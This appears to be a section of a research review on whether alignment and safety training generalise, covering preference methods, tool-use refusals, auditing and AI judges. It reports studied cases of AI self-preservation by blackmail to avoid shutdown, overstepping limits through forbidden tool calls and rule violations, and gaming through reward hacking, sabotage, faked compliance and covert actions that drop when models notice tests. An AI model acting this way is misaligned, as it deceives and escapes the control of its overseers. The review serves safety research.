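- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a simpler relative of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more probable and the others less so. Three answers that score 2, 4 and 6 have the same effect as three that score 12, 14 and 16. PPO trains an extra network to estimate what score to expect, and GRPO uses the group's average instead.

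The table gives win rates against the reference summaries, in per cent, for models trained on Reddit data alone. The judge was GPT-5-nano.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 |
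| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 |

For Llama, DPO, GRPO and PPO are within two points of one another on news, the relevant test of generalisation. DPO has a much larger gap between Reddit and news than the other two because it did much better on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues interpret DPO's result as overfitting to cues that work only on Reddit, but the larger gap alone doesn't show that it generalises worse.

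DPO added 45 points to the untrained model's win rate on Reddit and 42 on news, so nearly all of its gain carried over. SFT added 15 points on Reddit and 20 on news. Most of the gap between each model's Reddit and news results was there before alignment training, when Llama won only 16% of comparisons on news. That figure is so low that the untrained model may often have failed to produce a proper summary, in which case part of every method's gain on news came from learning what the task was.

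PPO's negative gap is harder to explain. After PPO training on Reddit preferences, Llama's Reddit summaries scored well below those of SFT, while its news summaries improved by 24 points. The pattern did not recur with OLMo, where PPO scored higher on Reddit than on news. The table reports no margins of error or repeated runs, so the negative gap is a weak basis for preferring PPO.

The methods ranked differently on OLMo, so the Llama results alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a method for it. On news, ORPO was the worst method for Llama but the best for OLMo, by 11 points. DPO had a gap of only about −1 point for OLMo, but it had barely changed the model on either dataset, so the small gap does not show that it generalized well.

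### From engineers to cooks

In the second experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on questions and answers from one Reddit forum, AskEngineers, and tested them on another, AskCulinary. The reference was the answer that people had preferred. Here the shift hardly mattered, and the six Llama models won between 58% and 62% of comparisons on the cooking questions.

This is weak evidence of good generalisation because the untrained Llama model won 61%, so there was almost no gain to carry over. With OLMo, SFT did best on the cooking questions, with 64%, and none of the five preference methods reached 59%. The advantage of preference training over imitation in the summary experiments therefore does not extend to every task.

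The judge, GPT-5-nano, may also have missed differences that matter to cooks. One user asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The DPO model trained on engineers' answers wrote about fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire, whereas models also trained on cooking answers wrote about stock, gravy and flavour. GPT-5-nano often rated these two kinds of answer as similarly helpful. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that it gives too much weight to a clear, logical structure and too little to what cooks expect. If so, the test only partly captured the difference between the two forums' standards for a good answer.

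The team checked its judge against people on this task. For each forum, three volunteers, who did not need any expertise, chose the more helpful answer in each of 60 pairs. Leaving out ties, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 78% of the time on engineering and 62% to 80% on cooking. The volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking.

Agreement looks weaker when measured by Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Among the volunteers, kappa averaged 0.25 for engineering and 0.30 for cooking. Between the judge and individual volunteers, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.55. The judge agreed with the volunteers about as well as another volunteer would, but the volunteers often disagreed with each other about what was helpful.

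For summaries, where the methods differed most, the team relied on earlier studies that had compared GPT-4 with people. Those studies tested a different judge on the output of different models, so nobody had checked the judge that produced the news figures (36% for SFT and 59% for GRPO) on the summaries it scored.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

Developers who know where a model will be used can prepare it for that setting. The broadband company from the earlier example may have many questions from tenants, even without labels for which answers are good. Karouzos and colleagues tried two methods for this situation.

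Including examples from the new source in the SFT stage can improve performance on that source. When Llama learnt from both Reddit summaries and news highlights before DPO on Reddit preferences, its win rate on news rose from 58% to 69%. Without DPO, the mixture raised it from 36% to 57%. The order of training also affected the results: SFT on news and then on Reddit reached 56% on news, but the reverse order reached only 35%, perhaps because the late switch to news highlights damaged the summarising skill the model had already learnt.

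The other remedy is pseudo-labelling, which uses a larger model to generate the missing preference data. The larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three answers to each prompt from the new source. The team paired each of these with the original human answer and labelled the model's answer as better, without asking anyone to compare the two. They then trained the smaller models on these pairs.

The win rates on news rose sharply, as the second and third columns show. The last two columns give a variety score, explained below, where 0 means that all summaries of an article have the same meaning.

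| Llama-3.1-8B | News win rate, Reddit data | News win rate, teacher's answers | Variety, Reddit data | Variety, teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36% | 83% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 58% | 79% | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 51% | 83% | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 35% | 82% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| PPO | 60% | 61% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GRPO | 59% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.25 |

OLMo also improved, to between 61% and 72% on news. A tenth of the teacher's data worked about as well as all of it for the four methods the team tested this way. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data for the new setting often matters more than the choice of method, and the table supports this, except for PPO.

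It is less clear whether the summaries got that much better. The pairs taught the models to write like the teacher and unlike the human references. In the test, an AI judge then chose between a model's summary and a human reference. When the team gave GPT-5-nano 200 of the training pairs, it preferred the teacher's text in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. The team took this as confirmation that the labels were sound, but a judge that liked the way large language models write would give the same result.

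Some details suggest a general effect of style. SFT on the teacher's news summaries also raised Llama's win rate on Reddit posts from 60% to 96%, although that training included no Reddit posts. In the three examples that Karouzos and colleagues print, the summaries learnt from the teacher are at least about twice as long as the references. They use full, even sentences, while the highlights are terse.

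Another explanation is that a 70-billion-parameter teacher may well write better summaries than a news site's list of highlights, and people might prefer them almost as often as the judge did. The human raters of 2020 also found the highlights poor. They preferred the first three sentences of the article, and they rated T5, a model trained on news summaries, above the highlights (5.92 against 5.54). The teacher and the judge also come from different companies, so the judge was not favouring its own text.

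Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published figures are not enough to separate them. That would require people to compare summaries from the pseudo-labelled model with those from the model trained on mixed examples, using the same articles and without the highlights. Until then, the increase from 58% to 79% for DPO shows that the judge's verdicts changed, but only suggests how much readers would benefit.

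### Loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues measured variety by having each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 texts. They counted distinct words and phrases, subtracted the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of summaries from 1, and checked for contradictions between summaries.

PPO produced much less variety than SFT on the first two measures and about the same on the third. When one summary was taken for each of many different texts, PPO's summaries were also a little more alike than SFT's. Tightening the drift penalty lowered both quality and variety in these experiments, even though it keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

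Karouzos and colleagues used the same approach and found that every preference method reduced the variety of meaning when trained on Reddit data. PPO reduced it most, from 0.46 to 0.21. Learning from the teacher reduced it to almost nothing for four of the six methods. GRPO kept a variety score of 0.25 while winning 80% of comparisons on news, so a method can achieve a high win rate without losing almost all variety.

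A lack of variety among summaries of a single article may be harmless or even welcome, since a reader wants one accurate summary. The printed examples, however, show repetition across different articles. After DPO on the teacher's answers, Llama summarised articles about food fads, a Greek island and football rules with nearly the same template, beginning each with "The article discusses". A win rate cannot detect this repetition because the judge evaluates one article at a time, but a person who read 50 of the summaries in a row would notice it.

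### Five qualities instead of one

A single win rate also combines qualities that may change in different directions. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) scored five such qualities separately: factuality, safety, conciseness, diversity and proactivity. Proactivity here means offering a useful alternative when refusing a harmful request. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of AlpacaFarm instructions and safety data. Their tests included AlpacaEval, Sequential Instructions, Reddit summaries and two outside collections of harmful prompts.

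The judge, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each answer with a reference, and a tie counted as a success, so these scores are higher than win rates that leave ties out would be. In a check on 1,920 answers, the judge agreed with expert annotators on 98.4% of safety verdicts and 84.8% of proactivity verdicts.

The table shows some results at the more random sampling setting. The first two columns give generalisation gaps on AlpacaEval in percentage points. The last two show how often the models answered harmful requests, first on the training source and then on BeaverTails, one of the outside collections.

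| Method | Factuality gap | Conciseness gap | Harmful requests answered, training source | Harmful requests answered, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.5 | 12.5 | 19.5% | 58.1% |
| DPO | 10.3 | 17.5 | 1.5% | 11.0% |
| KTO | 12.8 | 8.2 | 4.0% | 28.6% |
| ORPO | 15.5 | 17.8 | 8.5% | 41.6% |
| PPO | 18.8 | 6.0 | 5.2% | 17.9% |

No method was best at everything. PPO lost the most factuality on AlpacaEval and the least conciseness, while DPO did roughly the opposite. DPO's long answers helped it offer alternatives when it refused, but they added needless text when it answered ordinary questions. A single overall win rate would have merged these differences, and it would have depended on how much the judge liked long answers.

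On Reddit summaries, DPO and KTO had negative gaps for conciseness, of −10 and −13 points, but they had scored low on conciseness on the training source and so had more room to improve. Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst on factuality, although by their own gaps PPO did worse on both AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions.

The safety comparison is fair among the four preference methods but not between them and SFT, because the SFT model was trained only on instructions, without the safety data. Among the four, models that performed similarly on the training source differed more on BeaverTails. The KTO model answered 4% of harmful requests from the training source and the PPO model 5%, but on BeaverTails the rates were 29% for KTO and 18% for PPO.

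The team also used PPO's reward model for best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. On DataAdvisor, the other outside collection, this helped only slightly. With the less random setting, best-of-16 answered 88% of the harmful requests, compared with 91% for SFT and 0.4% for PPO. The reward model may have failed on these prompts, or the candidates may not have included a safe answer. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that best-of-16 depends on the model that writes the candidates.

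### Where the studies agree and conflict

The best-supported finding is that preference training usually produces better summaries and better answers to instructions than SFT, on new data as well as old. Human judges found this for news summaries in 2020, and GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano later gave similar judgements on other models. ORPO on Llama and the cooking questions are exceptions. None of these studies fully separates the effect of the training method from that of the extra human or machine judgements used in preference training, so the additional feedback could explain the improvement.

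The studies do not agree on which preference method to use. Karouzos and colleagues found that PPO and DPO performed nearly equally well on news for both models they trained, while Janiak and colleagues found that each was better on different qualities. ORPO generalised poorly on safety in one study and on summaries with Llama in the other, but it was the best of the source-only methods for OLMo. Because the results depend so much on the base model, developers would do better to compare the methods on their own model than to follow a published ranking.

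Kirk and colleagues found similar gaps for SFT and PPO between Reddit and news, but the later Llama experiment, using the same data, found gaps of +23.5 points for SFT and −15.4 for PPO. The base model, training settings and judge all differed, so the cause could be any of them. If both teams had scored a shared set of answers with both judges, they could at least have ruled out the judge.

The disagreement over variety is easier to resolve, because the large losses all come from summaries. Janiak and colleagues trained general assistants and found only small overall differences between methods. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful differences among their general assistants, though they suspected that the measures of variety work poorly on long answers.

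Apart from InstructGPT, the main models in these experiments have 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading assistants, and each learnt from one or two datasets rather than the broad mixture a commercial developer would use. Only the 2020 human ratings give direct evidence here on the effect of size. PPO's lead over SFT on news was 0.60 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.84 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is encouraging but covers a narrow range of sizes. Pretraining probably also included plenty of news for all these models, so the articles were new only to their alignment training. Results could be much worse on a subject that pretraining had hardly covered.

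## Experiments that move safety training into new settings

Janiak and colleagues' safety tests changed only where the harmful requests came from. A deployed model may also gain access to tools, face temptations that no training example described, or go through further training for another purpose.

### From refusing in chat to refusing with tools

A scaffold is software that turns a language model into an agent by giving the model information, carrying out its commands and returning the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that inferring an agent's safety from chat answers requires two assumptions: that the answers predict how the same model will behave inside a scaffold, and that good behaviour in a few situations predicts good behaviour in the many others the agent will meet.

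One example is a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire describes the situation, mentions that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. An agent would have to work this out from a colleague's email, found among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would tell it that it had a choice to make. Alignment training on short chat answers has the same weakness as the questionnaire. Training inside one scaffold may not be enough either, because outside developers can put a released model into scaffolds its maker has never seen.

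Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence for a difference is preliminary and its size unclear. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in five open-weight models, using matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was ordinary chat, and another gave the model tools, such as functions for retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. Short programs checked every tool call against a list of 20 forbidden actions, so the results for tool calls did not depend on an AI judge.

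The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would be all zeros if refusal carried over perfectly from chat to tool use, and the last two columns would be equal if refusals in chat were unrelated to tool use. Llama was about half as likely to make an unsafe call when it had refused the request in chat, but for Qwen the refusal made little difference. Command R has the lowest rates mainly because it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

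The wording may explain part of the gap, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions did not. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, also had a large effect on some models. When it included safety reminders, Gemma made unsafe tool calls for 3% of the requests it had refused in chat, compared with 25% under a neutral prompt. The reminders made almost no difference for Mistral (23% compared with 25%).

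Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a related failure in six leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt instructed the model to check that each call was authorised. An evaluator who read only the final messages would have marked all 219 cases as safe.

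Cartagena and Teixeira use the share of runs without a forbidden call as their main measure of safety, rather than the number of these contradictions, because a model that never refuses anything would have none. Changing the system prompt moved that share by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. Software that blocked the forbidden calls did not make the models attempt fewer of them.

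Training a model to refuse harmful requests in plain text sometimes carries over to its tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot that fine-tuned open-weight models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of these examples involved a tool. On 296 other harmful requests, three combinations of model and training recipe showed some transfer to tool calls, and they still used the tool normally for harmless requests. Llama-3.2-3B also made fewer harmful calls, but its use of the tool for harmless requests fell to 81%. Each result comes from a single training run.

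Anthropic found the same split between chat and agent tasks in a model that had learnt to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in coding environments Anthropic used for its real models. Besides cheating, the model began to attempt sabotage and fake good behaviour. Standard safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked.

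### Better examples and better reasons

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar weakness. In fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to a gap in the safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chat without tools.

They measured the problem with honeypots, scenarios in which a model can gain something by misbehaving. Theirs involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The team then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant did not misbehave. This only lowered the rate to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about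 1%.

Those results are close to in-distribution because the training scenarios imitated the test. The team found that training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

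The most useful training set looked much less like the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the model for advice. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots, and gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without Claude's revision of each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the model misbehaved in 19% of honeypot runs.

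So chat training can improve an agent's behaviour, which one would not expect from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument. Format still had some effect, since adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training reduced misbehaviour even though the tools were of no use for the requests. All of this evidence comes from one company's models and tests, and Claude wrote much of the training data.

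### Is safe behaviour harder to generalise?

Better data may not solve the whole problem. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues that how to do a task safely depends on the task's details in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

Slutzky and colleagues make this precise with the Lipschitz constant. If each task has a best way of acting, the constant is the largest change in that best way relative to the change in the task. When it is small, similar tasks have similar best actions, so a model can work out what to do from the examples it has seen. When it is large, a slightly different task may require very different behaviour. For a simple type of control system, they proved that the constant with a safety requirement is at least some multiple of the constant without one. Depending on the system, that multiple can be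 arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the proof does not guarantee that safety is harder.

They also tested the idea on a language model, a small Llama that learnt to do customer-records tasks in a simulated web browser by imitating GPT-5.2. In one version, GPT-5.2 had to follow safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address before continuing, and in the other it had none. The table shows how far the Llama model's actions were from GPT-5.2's.

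| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety requirements | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student learnt both styles about equally well on familiar tasks, but the safe style carried over much less well to unfamiliar ones. The error includes any departure from the teacher, harmful or not, so the student of the safe teacher may still have been the safer of the two.

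### When the examples fit more than one motive

A model can also learn the right actions for the wrong reason. One proposed remedy is alignment midtraining, in which developers train a model on documents about how it should behave before they teach it to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19% by using documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems.

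*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in an invented world where the model chooses ships for trading runs. One model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

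When the team tested the models on cases where the two motives conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined how each model generalised from the same examples. But when 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. The other examples fitted both motives, so those 164 were the only ones that showed which motive to follow.

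Ordinary chat tests did not detect the change. The model that now usually chose profit knew the charter as well as before and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether models would follow rules they had only read about. All seven clauses of the charter appeared in the documents, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it had not. For the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them.

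The effect of the documents also depended on the type of training that followed. In another Gemma model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the two teams used different models, documents and tests. Baines and colleagues kept their later training short, and warn that leading companies may do midtraining differently.

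Narrow training can have broad effects even when nobody intends to teach a motive. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, which a test of coding alone would have missed. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class. The code was the same, so the model seems to have learnt something from the apparent intention behind it.

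### Safety training that carried over

Kumar and colleagues got better results on unfamiliar harmful requests by changing the order of the training data. Their method sorts preference pairs by how well the model handles them before DPO training, then trains in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones. Each stage introduces harder pairs gradually. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference point for the drift penalty.

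The average rate of harmful answers across three models and three outside collections fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9%. Gradually introducing harder pairs, without the separate stages, produced 9.7 points of that 13.6-point drop.

The team also looked separately at kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts.

| Kind of harm | Standard DPO | Staged training | Reduction |
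|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% | 73% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the failure rate fell by more percentage points for the rare kinds. But the two groups improved about equally in relative terms, and the models still failed more often on the rare kinds. Encouragingly, thin coverage did not weaken the effect. The models continued to answer nearly all harmless requests that only looked dangerous, so they hadn't simply learnt to refuse more.

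The team first removed these models' built-in safety training. The original versions already gave few harmful answers, leaving much less room for improvement. The method may help larger models more. In single training runs, it lowered the harmful-answer rate by 1.6 points for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 29 points for an 8-billion-parameter model.

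Agents can also learn to respect limits in a way that carries over to new settings. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated office work with explicit limits, such as a cap on requests to a paid service. The work could always be finished within the limits, but breaking them earned more reward than any permitted strategy.

Training on the reward alone taught the model to break the rules. In the task with the paid service, the share of runs that finished the work without any violation fell from 73% to 25%. Shen then trained another copy of the model with a penalty of 1 for any violation during a run, and the share rose to 92%. In theory, such a penalty works if it is larger than the extra reward the model could get by breaking a rule instead of using the best permitted strategy. For example, if breaking the cap earned 0.9 and the best permitted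 strategy earned 0.6, any penalty above 0.3 would make compliance the better choice.

When Shen raised the cap, the penalised model made permitted use of the extra allowance in 94% of runs, so it was responding to the limit itself rather than avoiding violations by using the service as little as possible.

The penalised model still respected limits when the permission was reworded, and when one overall cap was replaced by a separate cap for each account, a rule that was not in its training. On 32 new tasks where the rules for evidence changed partway through, it finished safely in 89.1% of runs, against 53.1% for the model trained on reward alone. Both models did worse when receiving an approval created new obligations (62.5% against 27.1%). The reward-only model had been rewarded for violations, so part of the gap exists because its training made it less safe, not because the penalty made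 the other model safer.

The habit of breaking rules also spread. Even when breaking them increased the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, the model trained on reward alone committed profitable violations in 97.9% of restricted runs on the paid-service task. Shen's programs checked the full record of each run for violations, which would be much harder in a real office than in the simulated one.

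Safety training can also survive later training for a different purpose. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with four models that did badly on safety in agent tasks, despite their original safety training. Further safety training improved them greatly. The researchers then trained them to be more helpful, and 84% of the safety gain remained. An AI evaluator scored both safety and helpfulness, so the 84% figure also depends on its judgement. In Baines and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, 164 examples reversed a model's behaviour, possibly because those examples directly contradicted the earlier lesson, while helpfulness training mostly does not.

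### Held-out benchmarks for ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, designed a much broader test that included new settings. They assigned teams of AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and following instructions hidden in a document. The agents experimented on small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

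For each failure, the agents tried to improve the scores on three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). They were not allowed to see the test examples. A further benchmark, which the agents did not know about, measured whether the improvement carried over. It differed from the others in at least one of three ways:

- **Scenario.** For power seeking, the held-out benchmark used different text-adventure games from the same collection.
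- **Domain.** For made-up claims, the agents worked on benchmarks that compare answers with source documents, and the held-out one tested whether summaries were consistent with their sources.
- **Format.** For hidden instructions, the held-out benchmark moved from text tasks to an agent with tools.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Methods the team chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Varied benchmarks mattered because improving the score on just one did not lead to general improvement.

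The held-out benchmarks tested the same mechanism in a new setting. Chen and colleagues distinguish a model that lies under pressure from one that lies because someone instructs it to, and they did not expect a remedy for one to work on the other. Their results therefore show that a known failure can be reduced in unfamiliar situations, but provide little evidence about failures that nobody has described yet.

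All ten reported methods also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The methods still passed the team's check for lost abilities because, with 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only larger drops.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But unlike the people, the agents could see their scores and try again. Their best method was also chosen from roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search through many ideas quickly, but it does not show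 that their ideas are better than people's.

### How an automated audit works

A fixed benchmark contains only the situations that its makers thought of. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in which one AI model makes up new situations for another. An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, called a seed, that describes the behaviour to look for.
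2. A model called the auditor reads the seed and invents a scenario. For a housing association's assistant, it might pretend to be a tenant who wants a neighbour's phone number.
3. The auditor talks to the model under test and adapts to its replies. Chen and colleagues ran conversations of one, three and five turns.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores the worst behaviour in it from 1 to 10, following a written scale. On the scale for harmful requests, 1 is a clear refusal and 8 to 10 means concrete, usable help.
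5. The researcher repeats this many times, both for the trained model and for the same model before training, and compares their scores.

The auditor invents the scenarios, so the audit differs from the training benchmarks in both situations and format. The trained small models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of failure and conversation length.

In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri audit scores to guide the search. After about 60 hours, the Opus model reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released version's 72%. Because the search targeted those scores, the audit wasn't an independent test, and the result doesn't show how well the improvement would carry over to a different test.

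The AI models that act as auditor and judge can also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles when auditing the small models. If Claude fails to recognise some kind of harm, it may neither create scenarios that test for that harm nor flag it in a transcript.

Human reviewers can catch some of these errors by reading a sample of the transcripts. Suppose the housing assistant gives out the neighbour's number and the judge scores this 8. A reviewer might see that, two turns earlier, the auditor had shown the assistant the neighbour's signed consent to share it. In that case, the model behaved reasonably and the scenario was faulty. In another transcript, the assistant might refuse to give the number but mention which flat the neighbour lives in, and the judge might score this 1. To find such misses, reviewers have to read low-scoring transcripts as well as high-scoring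 ones. They can also check whether the scenario was believable and whether the model remarked that it was being tested.

Chen and colleagues did something similar before accepting a benchmark, reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to confirm that the labels were correct and that bad responses reflected the behaviour being tested rather than confusion about the task. Reviewers still can't find harms in scenarios that the auditor never generates, so people also need to write some seeds from their own knowledge of where the model will be used.

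### Covert actions and awareness of the test

A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, ran into this problem when they tried to train models not to scheme. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues measured scheming indirectly by counting covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

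"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" studies deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety principles and reason about them before it acts. Here the principles prohibited covert actions and deception. The study used 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were far from the training tasks. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards, though further searching still turned up some covert actions.

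However, the trained models also recognised more often, in their written reasoning, that they were being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, they found that greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from the models becoming better at spotting tests. How much can't be determined from the experiment, so 0.4% may be too low an estimate for real use.

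In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. This rules out misleading improvements that come from the model recognising more tests, but the model may still recognise as many as it did before.

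## How reliable human and AI judges are on unfamiliar material

Apart from the experiments in which a program checked the outcome, almost every result so far depends on a judge's verdict. An AI judge is also a trained model, so the shift that makes the model under test less reliable may do the same to the judge. If a housing association's assistant and its judge both learnt the same out-of-date rule about deposits, the judge will mark the assistant's wrong answers to tenants as correct.

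### The original case for AI judges

Much of the trust in AI judges is based on a study by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to maths. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same answers.

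When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, GPT-4 agreed with users' votes 87% of the time, again excluding ties.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a typical rater on general chat. But agreement rose from about 70% when the two models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A developer choosing between two training methods usually compares similar models, so the lower figure is more relevant. The study also largely left out safety.

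### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of similar answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs and favoured whichever answer came first for 30%. An early version of Claude favoured the first answer for 75%.

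One remedy for a judge's bias towards the first answer is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict holds. Another is to randomise the order, which stops the bias from favouring either model but still shrinks the measured difference between them. Suppose the order is randomised and a model should win 80% of comparisons. If the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 10% of them, the model's win rate will be 77%. If the judge does this in 30% of comparisons on a new source, the win rate there will be 71%. The judge's bias alone will make the model seem to have a generalisation gap of six points.

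Position bias varies between datasets. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies. Among the judges they ran several times with the answers in both orders, the median share of verdicts that changed with the order was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. The share rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B but fell from 4% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest judges.

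Asking a judge the same question several times won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of these judges, with a reliability score of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias.

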